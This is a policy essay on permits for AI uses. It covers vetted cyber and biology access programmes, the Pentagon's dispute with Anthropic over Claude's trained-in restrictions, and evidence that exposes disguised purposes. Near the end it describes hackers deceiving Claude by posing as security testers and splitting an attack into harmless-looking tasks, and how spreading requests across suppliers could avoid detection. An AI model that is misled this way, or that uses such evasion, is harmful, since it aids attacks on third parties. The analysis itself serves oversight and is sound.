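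In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found usage policies for only 106, or 21.2 percent, and doubt that courts would enforce many of these. A usage policy normally binds people only if they agree to it, and American courts have been sceptical of terms shown only through a link that users don't have to click.

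Usage policies can also conflict with the licence. Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, gives everyone broad rights to use the model, which leaves little room for a separate policy to restrict them. Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2 percent of the sample, mostly use Apache 2.0, and their model cards (the pages that describe them) do not mention Alibaba's usage policy. Copyright requires a human author, so it may not protect model weights at all, in which case a copyright licence gives the developer little to enforce.

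Better drafting could fix some of these faults, but the developer would still not know who was breaking the licence. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking". Software can scan a product for licensed code, but this may not reveal what customers do with the product. Neither study measured how often people violate the licences. A clause may still deter a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but is unlikely to stop a criminal.

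### Vetted access to cybersecurity and biology capabilities

OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further with the models they host. Both restrict what their strongest models will do in cybersecurity, but relax the restrictions for customers they have vetted. The table combines the tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, with those of OpenAI's Daybreak programme. Penetration testing means attacking a computer system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses.

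| Tier | Typical work | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users |
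| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Reviewing code, analysing malware, checking that patches work | Organisations and individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research | Organisations |

These approvals closely resemble use permits, and some of their numerical limits are enforced automatically. If an organisation exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

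Much of the vetting concerns who the applicant is. Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their registration details and describe their security work. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that the company checks their government ID and the condition of their device.

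The higher tiers also require evidence about the work. An in-house team applying for Red Team Access must show that its company has a security programme and that the team is competent, for example through professional certificates. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance.

That last condition is a good substitute for judging intent. Anthropic cannot know what a tester is thinking, but the owner of a system either agreed to the test or did not. The condition would be harder to apply to other uses of AI, because few have one obvious person whose consent makes the purpose legitimate. Anthropic also seems to accept a general confirmation, without asking for paperwork for each test.

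OpenAI's terms for organisations closely resemble the conditions of a permit. Customers may use the access only for approved defensive purposes and only through their own staff. They must report any suspected misuse and any change to the facts in their application. If someone uses a customer's credentials in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limit on liability does not apply.

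OpenAI has similar arrangements for biology. Under its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organisation's research purpose must fit its institutional mission, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the type and quantity of a chemical to match the declared purpose. The organisation must also name a person to watch for insider threats and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI restricts its specialist biology model separately, and *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* states that a subscription does not automatically give access.

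Anthropic's experience with biology shows why a company might prefer vetting users to filtering subjects. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent in August to reduce false positives. The size of the cut suggests most of the blocks had stopped harmless work. Anthropic still barred dual-use subjects such as virology and toxicology. A subject filter treats a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker alike if they ask the same question, whereas a company that issues permits can consider who is asking.

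### Records, refusals and appeals

Participants in Anthropic's cybersecurity programme must generally let the company retain their data to look for misuse. By default, the programme also requires that people be able to review automated safety warnings. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention can keep it for internal work. OpenAI does not promise participants zero data retention, and it keeps some safeguards active after approval.

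The permission does not extend to the participant's customers. A security firm needs Anthropic's separate approval for each service it offers to clients, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model directly. OpenAI bars Daybreak from customer-facing products and refers companies that want to build them to a separate partner programme. These rules prevent an approved firm from giving thousands of unvetted people access.

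They also give the licensor power over competitors. OpenAI sells its own security tools under the Daybreak name and also decides which other security companies may build on the same capabilities. Nothing in its published criteria suggests that it would refuse a rival for commercial reasons. But the decision is at OpenAI's discretion, whereas a public authority could be required to give reasons for refusing a rival.

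Applicants have few rights if they are refused. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days, and those who qualify for a lower tier can use it while Anthropic considers them for the higher one. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI reserves a similar power to suspend customers without a refund.

If someone fails OpenAI's identity check and remains ineligible, OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it. The company also withdrew some individual users' access after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher complained that OpenAI had refused them after Anthropic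 approved them instantly. One complaint is little evidence of error rates, but the researcher had no way to find out whether the refusal was a mistake.

Neither company's programme pages give the number of applications, refusals or withdrawals. Anthropic gives only its target decision times, which are two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, where high demand is causing delays. The US export licensing office, which makes similar decisions, has reported its number of applications and its refusal rate. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell how often the AI companies turn applicants away.

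Anthropic already reviews each application for Specialized Access with the US government. Meanwhile, another part of the government was trying to remove Anthropic's models from its own systems.

### The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides later failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reports that Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

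In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Huamani's *Judge* (2026). The designation ended Anthropic's contract and restricted defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

The Department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction blocking one designation and the president's order while the case continued. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused to suspend the other designation. Lin ruled for Anthropic in August, and the appeals court ruled for the government in September.

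### The government's case

The government's strongest argument is about reliability. A commander who plans an operation around software needs to know that it will work when the operation begins. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that the Department had good grounds to doubt Claude's reliability.

Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into its models. According to Katsas, these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks that government users requested. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation already under way. This left the Department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". An ambiguous condition is more serious in a military operation than in most contracts because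 it could lead to deaths.

Government lawyers added that the Department has to trust its supplier because it cannot inspect an AI model as it would hardware, models being "so staggeringly enormous and opaque". They argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic, citing what they called the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", MeriTalk reports. They also argued that Anthropic could retain backdoor access to its models after the military had installed them.

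This reasoning helps to explain why the Department did not just cancel the contract. Even after a cancellation, a contractor could build Claude into a system it supplied to the military, and the same refusals might then appear where no commander expected them. The demand for all lawful uses also has a democratic basis, because voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon and Congress can change the law, but neither has a direct say over a company's usage policy.

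### The company's case and the two rulings

Anthropic argued that the government was retaliating against it for refusing unrestricted military use and for saying so publicly. Lin agreed. She called the Department "undisputedly free" to choose another supplier, but held that it had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had not given the company proper notice or a chance to respond.

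Lin relied partly on the government's conduct, which she thought was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its technology, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. Officials also continued to discuss work with Anthropic's newer Mythos model. Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models in national security systems, and that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

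She also ruled against eight other agencies that had ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products. She ruled for the government on the same claim against five more, including NASA and the Commerce Department, because the record did not show that they had taken final action.

The two courts considered separate designations, so their orders do not directly contradict each other, but they read the events very differently.

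| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the Department act? | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Department considered essential |
| Was Claude a particular security risk? | No | Yes, given its built-in restrictions and the dispute during an operation |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
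| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

The law that the D.C. Circuit applied defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise manipulate a product for purposes such as disrupting its use. It is debatable whether this definition covers a restriction that the supplier openly declares. Sabotage depends on secrecy, and Anthropic had put its terms in the contract. But a soldier whose software refuses a task has the same immediate problem whether or not the supplier gave a warning, and no one can tell from a contract every request that a trained model will refuse.

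The Department also had to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Keeping Claude out of systems used in operations would have been narrower than excluding it from all contractors' work for the Pentagon. The Department could reply that it cannot reliably trace where each contractor's software ends up.

The ruling could affect other suppliers that set conditions on use. CCIA, a technology industry association, criticised it in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. Anthropic asked the court in October to reconsider, arguing that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The majority answered the retaliation claim by saying that the Department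 had acted on the refused contract term, not on Anthropic's support for AI regulation. That distinction gives a company more protection when it argues for limits on AI than when it insists on them in a contract.

For now, the Department has most of what it wanted. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael as saying that Anthropic is "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". Michael had said in June that the Department was about two-thirds of the way through replacing Anthropic's technology with products from competitors, including OpenAI and Google. The availability of other suppliers weakens any restriction that one company imposes alone. Anthropic could withhold its model from a use but could not prevent that use if a competitor accepted the Department's terms.

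### Who may define a forbidden use

Neither of Anthropic's two exceptions has an obvious boundary. Katsas described how Claude might act on its own in war by identifying a target, deciding that the criteria for an attack were met and launching a weapon. If a soldier has five seconds to approve each launch, the weapon is not fully autonomous in that sense, but the soldier may contribute very little.

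Surveillance is at least as hard to define. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes a hypothetical system that combines information the government already holds or can buy, such as security camera footage and mortgage applications, and searches it for possible crimes. The government may have collected each item lawfully. A department with permission for all lawful uses could argue that it is allowed to run this system, while Anthropic could reasonably call it mass surveillance.

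Even under an "all lawful uses" standard, someone has to decide what the law allows. The government's own lawyers would usually decide first, and a court might never review their answer on a classified project. If Anthropic's definition prevails, a private company decides what the military may do with a tool it has come to depend on. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, so both are poor judges of a disputed case.

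LawAI's article proposes giving the decision to Congress. Congress would list sensitive government functions in which agencies could not use AI without congressional approval. The president would then submit a detailed plan for each system, covering its safeguards, its authorised users and its permitted and prohibited uses. Congress could amend the plan and approve that deployment by ordinary law, while the general ban stayed in place for other systems. Testing would have approval in advance, as would narrow systems unlikely to threaten people's liberty.

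This is a use permit with an elected licensor, and it would give the conditions an authority that a company's terms lack. The article concedes that Congress is gridlocked and has little technical expertise, and proposes a new research office to help it. A delay of months might be acceptable for a system that searches citizens' records but would be much harder to accept during a war. The article's suggested list includes domestic intelligence, criminal investigations and military deployments at home, but not weapons used abroad, so it would cover only one of Anthropic's two exceptions.

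People would still dispute the wording of an approved plan. The argument over the overseas operation suggests that someone must be able to interpret a military permit within hours. An arbitrator with a security clearance, independent of both the supplier and the commanders, could do this faster than Congress or a court.

### Whether the licensor can see the use

A licensor can enforce a condition only if it can detect violations. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. He also said a human makes the final decision. If that was true of this strike, Claude's involvement might not have broken either of Anthropic's conditions. But he could not check whether Claude had only summarised information or had effectively chosen the target.

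Lin's finding that Anthropic had no backdoor access helped the company in court, since a supplier that cannot reach its software can hardly sabotage it. That lack of access also makes it difficult for the company to monitor how the customer uses the model. The military has good reason to keep its systems closed, because a supplier that could read every request would learn a great deal about its operations.

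Anthropic can therefore monitor an independent security researcher, whose data it retains, more closely than it can monitor an army. Export officials can visit a foreign buyer to check what happened to the goods, but a software company has no comparable right to inspect its own government.

Restrictions trained into the model still work on a closed network, because they do not require anyone to monitor its use. They were the most practical means of enforcement, but the Department objected to them most because they made it doubt that Claude would perform. The model also has only the information it is given, so a request to summarise reports about a building may look the same whether the user is planning an evacuation or a strike.

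A permit for military use could require the customer to keep records of prompts, the model's outputs and who acted on them. Auditors with security clearance could examine those records after a serious incident without passing them to the supplier. Anthropic would still not see how the military used Claude, but the auditors, who would be outside the chain of command, could establish whether the military had met the permit's conditions.

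## How purposes are disguised, and what evidence exposes them

Auditors examining a permit holder's records would look for a gap between the purpose on the permit and what the holder actually does. In other fields, such gaps have arisen mainly when a seller put a false label on a product, when two organisations divided the work so that one gathered material for a lawful purpose and the other used it for something else, or when a company began with one purpose and later switched to another.

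### Peptides sold "for research use only"

Retatrutide is an experimental weight-loss drug developed by Eli Lilly. In a trial that Lilly reported in 2023, people on the highest dose lost an average of 24 percent of their body weight in 48 weeks. The FDA has not approved it, so nobody may sell it for human use outside clinical trials, but more than 100 companies appear to be doing so online. They state on their websites that the product is for research only and not for human consumption.

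Whoriskey's report for the consumer group Public Citizen, *The ‘Miracle Drug’ and the Peptide Craze Breaking the FDA*, describes how these companies also use social media influencers as sales affiliates. The influencers link to the seller's website, teach their followers how to inject the drug, and call it "ratatouille" or "GLP-3" to get past the platforms' filters.

The FDA judges these products under 21 CFR 201.128, the drug version of the intended-use rule it applied to WHOOP. In *Lovega LLC dba Pink Pony Peptides* (2026), a warning letter to one seller, the FDA quoted the seller's disclaimers and set them aside because other text on the website contradicted them. The seller claimed on one product page that retatrutide helped the body "torch fat, suppress appetite, regulate blood sugar", which made it an unapproved drug. The seller also offered bacteriostatic water, which people use to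 dissolve powdered drugs for injection. Because the seller offered the water alongside peptides that need dissolving, the FDA concluded that the water was meant for injection too.

The FDA did not cite any affiliates' videos. The regulation counts statements by a seller's representatives, but the FDA might have had to prove that an influencer was speaking for the company. The company's own product pages did not require such proof.

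Other sellers made similar mistakes. Kelley Drye's *FDA Turns Up the Heat on GLP 1 Dupes* mentions a website that told buyers to start with 0.25 mg a week. Legal 500's *Federal Regulators And State Boards Crack Down On RUO Peptides* (2026) reports that the FDA warned five more companies in August after finding dosing information, injection instructions and dose calculators on their sites. The FDA addressed the disclaimer only in a footnote in *Wholesale Peptide* (2026), a letter sent in June.

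A more careful seller could remove all this text, but other evidence would remain. In the Federal Register, the FDA lists shipping orders, statements in training sessions, and the repackaging of bulk goods into small bags as such evidence. In one import case, the agency relied partly on the importer having deleted references to a psychoactive ingredient from its website and blog. Courts have also considered who a company's customers are. That evidence is strong for peptides, because very few of the companies selling them for research seem to have researchers as customers.

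Prosecutors have used what sellers knew about their customers as evidence. *Massachusetts Couple Sentenced to Prison for Importing Misbranded Drugs From China* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) describes a couple who sold more than $2.5 million worth of drugs labelled for research while knowing that buyers would swallow or inject them. In an earlier case the department described, buyers falsely stated their purpose when they ordered, which suited both them and the sellers.

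### Why the sellers carried on

The legal test easily identified the real purpose, but enforcement mostly failed. Whoriskey counted 14 retatrutide sellers that had received FDA warning letters since December 2024. In May 2026, 11 of them were still advertising retatrutide or other unapproved peptides, and 8 were still selling retatrutide itself.

The letters may have had some effect, since six of the 14 companies had apparently stopped selling retatrutide. At least two of the letters were also less than two months old. But Pink Pony Peptides had been given 15 working days to respond, and a month after its letter, a woman associated with the company told customers on TikTok that it was "still in action".

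Stronger action takes years. The FDA warned Paradigm Peptides in 2022, and the company immediately replied that its products were not for human use. A second warning followed two years later, and prosecutors filed charges in October 2025. The owner received a 70-month prison sentence and had to forfeit $5 million, according to 95.3 MNC (2026). The case involved more than a false research label, as the company had also forged laboratory certificates and some products contained testosterone, according to Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Peptide vendor sentenced to six years for “incredible trail of harm”* (2026).

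The FDA has to work with the Justice Department to seize goods, obtain an injunction or prosecute. Joseph Daval, a former FDA lawyer whom Whoriskey interviewed, thinks the agency needs the power to act alone and many more lawyers. The agency may also lack political support, because Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, calls himself "a big fan of peptides". His department has since promised not to act against pharmacies and doctors that prepare six unapproved peptides under certain conditions, according to RAPS's *HHS will permit compounding of six peptides ahead of formal rulemaking*.

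People may be getting hurt. The FDA received 26 reports of adverse events linked to retatrutide in the first five months of 2026, compared with 10 in all of 2025. CBS News' *Two deaths were reported to the FDA* describes two later, unverified reports of deaths.

Eli Lilly is trying a different approach by pressing card processors and social media companies to cut sellers off, according to Reed (2026) in *Unapproved obesity drug spawns a black market frenzy*. Its demands that sellers stop had achieved little by August. Pressure on intermediaries makes sense because a website can ignore a letter more easily than it can do without payments. For AI, the equivalent intermediary is the company that hosts the model. It can close a customer's account without going to court, but nobody can cut off a user who has already downloaded the weights.

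### A research dataset that companies can use

LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, built a dataset of more than 5.85 billion images paired with text descriptions. Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was trained on part of it. Critics call this kind of arrangement data laundering: a research organisation gathers data under a copyright exception that companies cannot use, and a company then builds a commercial model with the data. LAION published its dataset openly, and Stable Diffusion's developers disclosed that they had used it, although the term implies concealment.

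The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copying one of his pictures. LAION had downloaded it from a stock photo website that prohibited automated downloading, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. Hamburg courts ruled against Kneschke in September 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, the appeal judges held that LAION could rely on the German exception for scientific data mining because it was a non-commercial association that conducts AI research. The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

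The judges considered LAION's own act, which was to copy each image and check whether it matched its description. They also discussed Germany's general data-mining exception, open to companies as well as researchers. CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* reports that, under that exception, they thought it irrelevant whether LAION ultimately wanted to help AI systems learn patterns, or whether later training of generative models would itself qualify. On this reasoning, even strong evidence of what companies did with the dataset would not have helped Kneschke much.

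European law has a safeguard against companies using research organisations as a front. An organisation loses the research exception if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. This rule would cover a private laboratory that a company funds in return for exclusive data. It does not work well for a public dataset, because a company that downloads the data on the same terms as everyone else has no preferential access, even if it paid for the work.

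However, the company cannot rely on the research organisation's exception. LAION's dataset contains links to images rather than the images, so a developer has to make its own copies to train on them. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled on OpenAI's use of song lyrics. According to the editors' summary at the head of LG München I (2025), the court held that the general exception covers copying needed to build training material but not the training itself. That ruling is also under appeal. If both rulings stand, German courts will judge each step separately, and a commercial developer will need its own legal basis for training.

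The US Copyright Office judges a dataset by its ultimate purpose, so it would consider how the dataset is later used and how closely the copying is connected to someone's profit. Non-profit status would not settle the matter. This approach is better at catching a sham, but it is hard on honest researchers, who cannot know what every later user will do with a dataset they publish.

A permit authority could avoid that problem by holding each organisation responsible for what it knew and arranged. A research group that shared data openly would keep its permission. One that a company had commissioned to gather data would count as part of the company's project, much as ROSS was held responsible for its contractors' copying.

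The most useful evidence of a planned transfer would be records of contracts, funding, shared staff and donated computing power, which can exist whether the final product is a hosted service or downloadable weights. The finished model is less informative. It may reproduce a picture or a watermark from its training data, but that does not show who collected the picture or on what terms. Developers would have to keep records of where each dataset came from, and an authority would need the power to see them. If a developer publishes weights without these records, later users cannot check where the data came from.

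### Photos stored in an app and reused for face recognition

A change of purpose is hard to prevent at the permit stage because the original application may be honest. The American company Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. In 2017 it added a feature that used face recognition to group pictures of the same person. Between September 2017 and August 2019, it also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to businesses under the name Paravision.

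NBC News reported the reuse in 2019. Everalbum had been fairly open about it with business customers, because a large private collection of photos was a selling point, but the app's users had much less reason to expect it. As with the peptide sellers, marketing exposed the second purpose, though this time the company was addressing two audiences.

In January 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement that required Everalbum to delete certain photos and facial data, along with the face recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. This is a strong remedy, because a company that had to delete only the data could continue to profit from models trained on it. But the Commission's case rested on allegations that Everalbum had misled people about when face recognition was switched on, and had kept photos after promising to delete them when users deactivated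 their accounts. If the company had described its plans accurately in its terms from the start, its use of the photos to develop face recognition would have been much harder to challenge.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) addresses the change of purpose directly. Under Article 5(1)(b), an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. This principle is called purpose limitation. A new purpose is allowed if the person consents or if certain laws provide for it. Otherwise, Article 6(4) requires the organisation to consider whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one, taking into account:

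- any link between the two purposes;
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the people concerned;
- the nature of the data, especially if it is sensitive;
- the possible consequences for those people;
- safeguards such as encryption.

Everalbum would probably fail this test. Storing someone's holiday photos has little to do with selling face recognition to businesses, and face data can be sensitive. According to the Commission's complaint, Everalbum did not give users' photos to those businesses. That safeguard counts in the company's favour, but it does not make the two purposes more closely related.

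The compatibility test allows some reuse of data. After a technical fault in 2018, the Hungarian internet and television provider Digi copied customers' data into a test database and then failed to delete the copy. In 2019 a hacker got into the database and reported the weakness to Digi, and Hungary's data protection authority fined the company. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that testing and fixing errors could be compatible with the original purpose of providing the service customers had paid for, but that Digi could keep the copy only as long as that work required. How long an organisation keeps data can therefore be evidence of its purpose, and is easier to establish than anyone's intentions.

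The GDPR also makes changes of purpose easier to detect. Organisations that collect data from people must tell them the purpose at the time, tell them again before using the data for a new purpose, and normally keep internal records of their purposes. An inspector can compare these documents with what the system now does. An AI permit should require the same kind of dated record. Otherwise, a company can redescribe its original purpose to match its current one.

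The regulation makes a large exception for scientific research, which it generally treats as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards. A company could therefore describe product development as research, or pass data to a research partner first, which brings back the problem of the divided chain. Purpose limitation also protects only personal data, so it would not stop a company from turning a system for summarising engineering reports into one for finding weaknesses in power stations. Article 25 of the EU's AI Act can shift a provider's duties to a customer that changes a system's purpose, but an authority still has to discover the change.

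### What evidence would exist for an AI system

The table compares evidence that has counted against a declared purpose, or could have, with what an investigator might find for a hosted AI service and for downloaded weights.

| Evidence | Example | Hosted AI service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Peptide sellers' product pages | Available if the user sells a product | Available if the user sells a product |
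| Prices | ROSS pricing its tool in line with Westlaw | Available for products on sale | Usually none for the weights, which are often free |
| Customers | Peptide buyers who are not researchers | Supplier knows its account holders, but not always their customers | Download counts reveal little about users |
| Quantities | Chemical stocks too large for the stated use | Number and type of requests | Hardware and electricity use, which reveal scale but not purpose |
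| Accompanying goods | Water for injection sold with peptides | Connected tools and data | Visible only on the user's systems |
| Retention | Digi's old test database | Supplier's and user's records | User's records |
| Logs | Requests that do not match a permit | Available if the supplier keeps them and may read them | Only if the user keeps them |

Marketing was the most useful evidence in the cases of ROSS, WHOOP and the peptide sellers, but it exists only when someone has a product to sell. There would be none if an employer secretly used a writing assistant to rank its staff. For internal uses like this, an investigator would probably learn more from what the system is connected to. If the employer has linked the assistant to its personnel files and promotion decisions, those connections, like the bottle of water beside the peptides, make sense for the hidden purpose but not for the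 declared one.

Prices are weaker evidence of purpose. A company that charges employers for each job applicant its software ranks reveals what the software is for. But most general AI services charge by subscription or by the amount of text processed, so the same price can cover writing a poem and deciding on a loan.

Logs can reveal that a user's stated purpose is false, even if the user never advertised the real one. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, who it believed were working for the Chinese state, had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. They told the model they worked for a security company doing defensive tests, and they divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless separately. Anthropic found the campaign by investigating suspicious activity. It had to look at many requests together, because each one fitted the false story reasonably well. Anthropic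 closed the accounts, but the hackers had already broken into a few of their targets.

The hackers could have made detection harder by spreading their requests across several suppliers, none of which would have seen the whole attack. Suppliers might therefore need to share warnings with one another or the permit authority. They would also need to keep logs long enough to find a pattern, which conflicts with customers' interest in privacy and with rules on how long companies may keep personal data. Anthropic already generally requires retention for its vetted cybersecurity access. A permit authority could require it for risky uses and let ordinary customers keep stricter privacy terms.

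Users who download a model's weights control nearly all the remaining evidence. A permit could require a hospital or bank to keep logs, record any further training and let inspectors see what it has connected to the model. The training data can reveal the purpose, since someone who trains a general model on thousands of CVs marked "hire" or "reject" probably wants it to select job applicants. An inspector who found that data would not need separate evidence of the user's intentions. But someone who downloads a model and never applies for a permit has no duty to keep such records and a strong reason to delete them. An investigator would usually have to wait for a complaint, an informer or evidence of harm before knowing whose computers to search.

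## What case-by-case decisions cost, and how predictable they are

Officials spend time deciding whether to grant a permit and reading the permit holder's logs. A regulator can save much of that time by fixing in advance which uses are lawful, but it will probably get more individual cases wrong. Lawyers and economists describe this as a choice between rules and standards.

### Rules and standards

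Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a judge to decide afterwards how fast was too fast. A rule takes more work to write, because someone has to study roads and accidents first, while a standard takes more work to apply, both for the judge and for drivers who have to guess what the judge will think.

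Kaplow treated a law's simplicity as separate from whether it is a rule or a standard, since a rule can run to hundreds of pages and a standard can depend on a single consideration. Rules have a reputation for forbidding harmless acts and allowing harmful ones, but lawmakers can often reduce both errors by putting more work into writing a more detailed rule.

A permit scheme can use either a rule or a standard. An authority that follows a published checklist applies a rule. If it is told only to approve "acceptable" uses, it applies a standard, because nobody knows what "acceptable" means until it decides a case. This is true even though it decides before the applicant acts. The standard gradually comes to work like a rule as the authority decides more cases and follows its own precedents.

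### When a rule is cheaper

A simple formula expresses the trade-off:

Total cost = F + n(c + eL)

F is the cost of writing the law, n is the number of decisions, and c is the cost of each one. The error rate, e, is the share of decisions that are wrong, and L is the loss from each wrong decision. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing the law (F) | $20 million | $2 million |
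| Cost of each decision (c) | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Error rate (e) | 15% | 5% |

Suppose a wrong decision costs $100,000. Under the rule, each decision costs $5,000 to make plus an average of $15,000 in errors, or $20,000. Under the standard, each decision costs $50,000 to make plus an average of $5,000 in errors, or $55,000. The rule saves $35,000 per decision, so it recovers its extra $18 million in drafting costs after about 514 decisions.

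If a wrong decision costs $1 million, each decision costs $155,000 under the rule and $100,000 under the standard. The two costs are equal when a wrong decision costs $450,000. Above that figure, the standard is cheaper for any number of applications, because it costs less per decision and is also cheaper to write.

A rule suits routine AI uses, such as sorting invoices or summarising meetings, because they are numerous and their mistakes usually cause small losses. But a case-by-case standard can cost less when there are few applications. With 100 applications and a $100,000 loss per error, the rule would cost $22 million and the standard $7.5 million. An authority facing an unfamiliar kind of use should therefore probably start case by case and write a rule once it has seen enough applications to know what the rule should contain.

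High-stakes uses, such as controlling part of a power grid, justify individual review, but when the possible losses are very large, even careful review is not enough. If a mistake would cost $1 billion, a 5 percent error rate means an average loss of $50 million per decision, a thousand times the cost of the review. The authority should then spend far more on each decision or limit the damage a mistake can do, for example by first allowing the system to control only one substation.

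The formula treats wrongly approving a use and wrongly refusing one as the same mistake. If an authority wrongly approves a medical tool, identifiable patients may be harmed, but if it wrongly refuses a good one, the patients who would have benefited may never know. Officials therefore have a reason to refuse too often. The formula also ignores patterns in the errors. A badly drafted rule produces the same mistake in every similar case, which makes the mistake easier to notice, but it may affect thousands of deployments before anyone does.

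The formula also omits the loss to people who abandon a lawful project because they cannot predict the decision. The size of that loss depends on how predictable standards are in practice.

### Counting fair use decisions

Fair use has a reputation for being unpredictable. *An Empirical Study of U.S. Copyright Fair Use Opinions, 1978-2005* (Beebe, 2008) examined this by coding the outcome of each fair use factor in 306 federal court opinions from 215 cases. Beebe later extended the count through 2019, to 579 opinions from 435 cases.

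Courts found fair use in 40.2 percent of the opinions Beebe studied. Appeals courts reversed the trial court in 31.3 percent of their majority opinions, and 11.3 percent of those opinions drew a dissent. Neither rate is unusual for federal civil cases. Beebe found no significant relation between judges' political leanings and their rulings. Male judges found fair use in 43.1 percent of opinions and female judges in 28.2 percent, a difference he could not explain.

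Market effect correlated most strongly with the overall result, at 0.85, followed by purpose at 0.80. In the 44 opinions where these two factors favored opposite sides, the result matched market effect in half and purpose in 36 percent.

These figures describe opinions that judges had already written. A judge might decide who should win and then interpret the factors to match. Beebe checked for this and found that judges generally admit when a factor goes against their conclusion. Even so, knowing that market effect usually agrees with the result is of little use to a developer who cannot predict how a judge will decide market effect.

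Sag (2012) studied this problem in *Predicting Fair Use*, using more than 280 cases. He explains in *Fair Use*, an overview of his research, that he tested the results against facts the parties could see before trial. The two that mattered most, he found, were whether the defendant had made a creative shift, roughly a change in the kind of work, and whether the use was directly commercial.

Travis reviews this research in *Reliable Sources?* and reports that defendants in Sag's study won about 40 percent of the time, rising to 47 percent if their use was not directly commercial. Knowing whether a use was directly commercial therefore helps only a little in predicting the outcome. Sag's findings also contradict the common belief that commercial users rarely win.

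The label "transformative" is much more closely tied to the result. Jiarui Liu studied every reported American decision on transformative use up to January 2017. *Jiarui Liu on the Dominance and Ambiguity of Transformative Use* (2019), a post on the blog Written Description, reports that courts found the use fair in 94 percent of the dispositive decisions that accepted it as transformative. But most of the uncertainty is then about whether a court will accept a use as transformative. ROSS and Thomson Reuters disagreed about whether ROSS's use was transformative, and the 94 percent figure would not have shown which of them was right.

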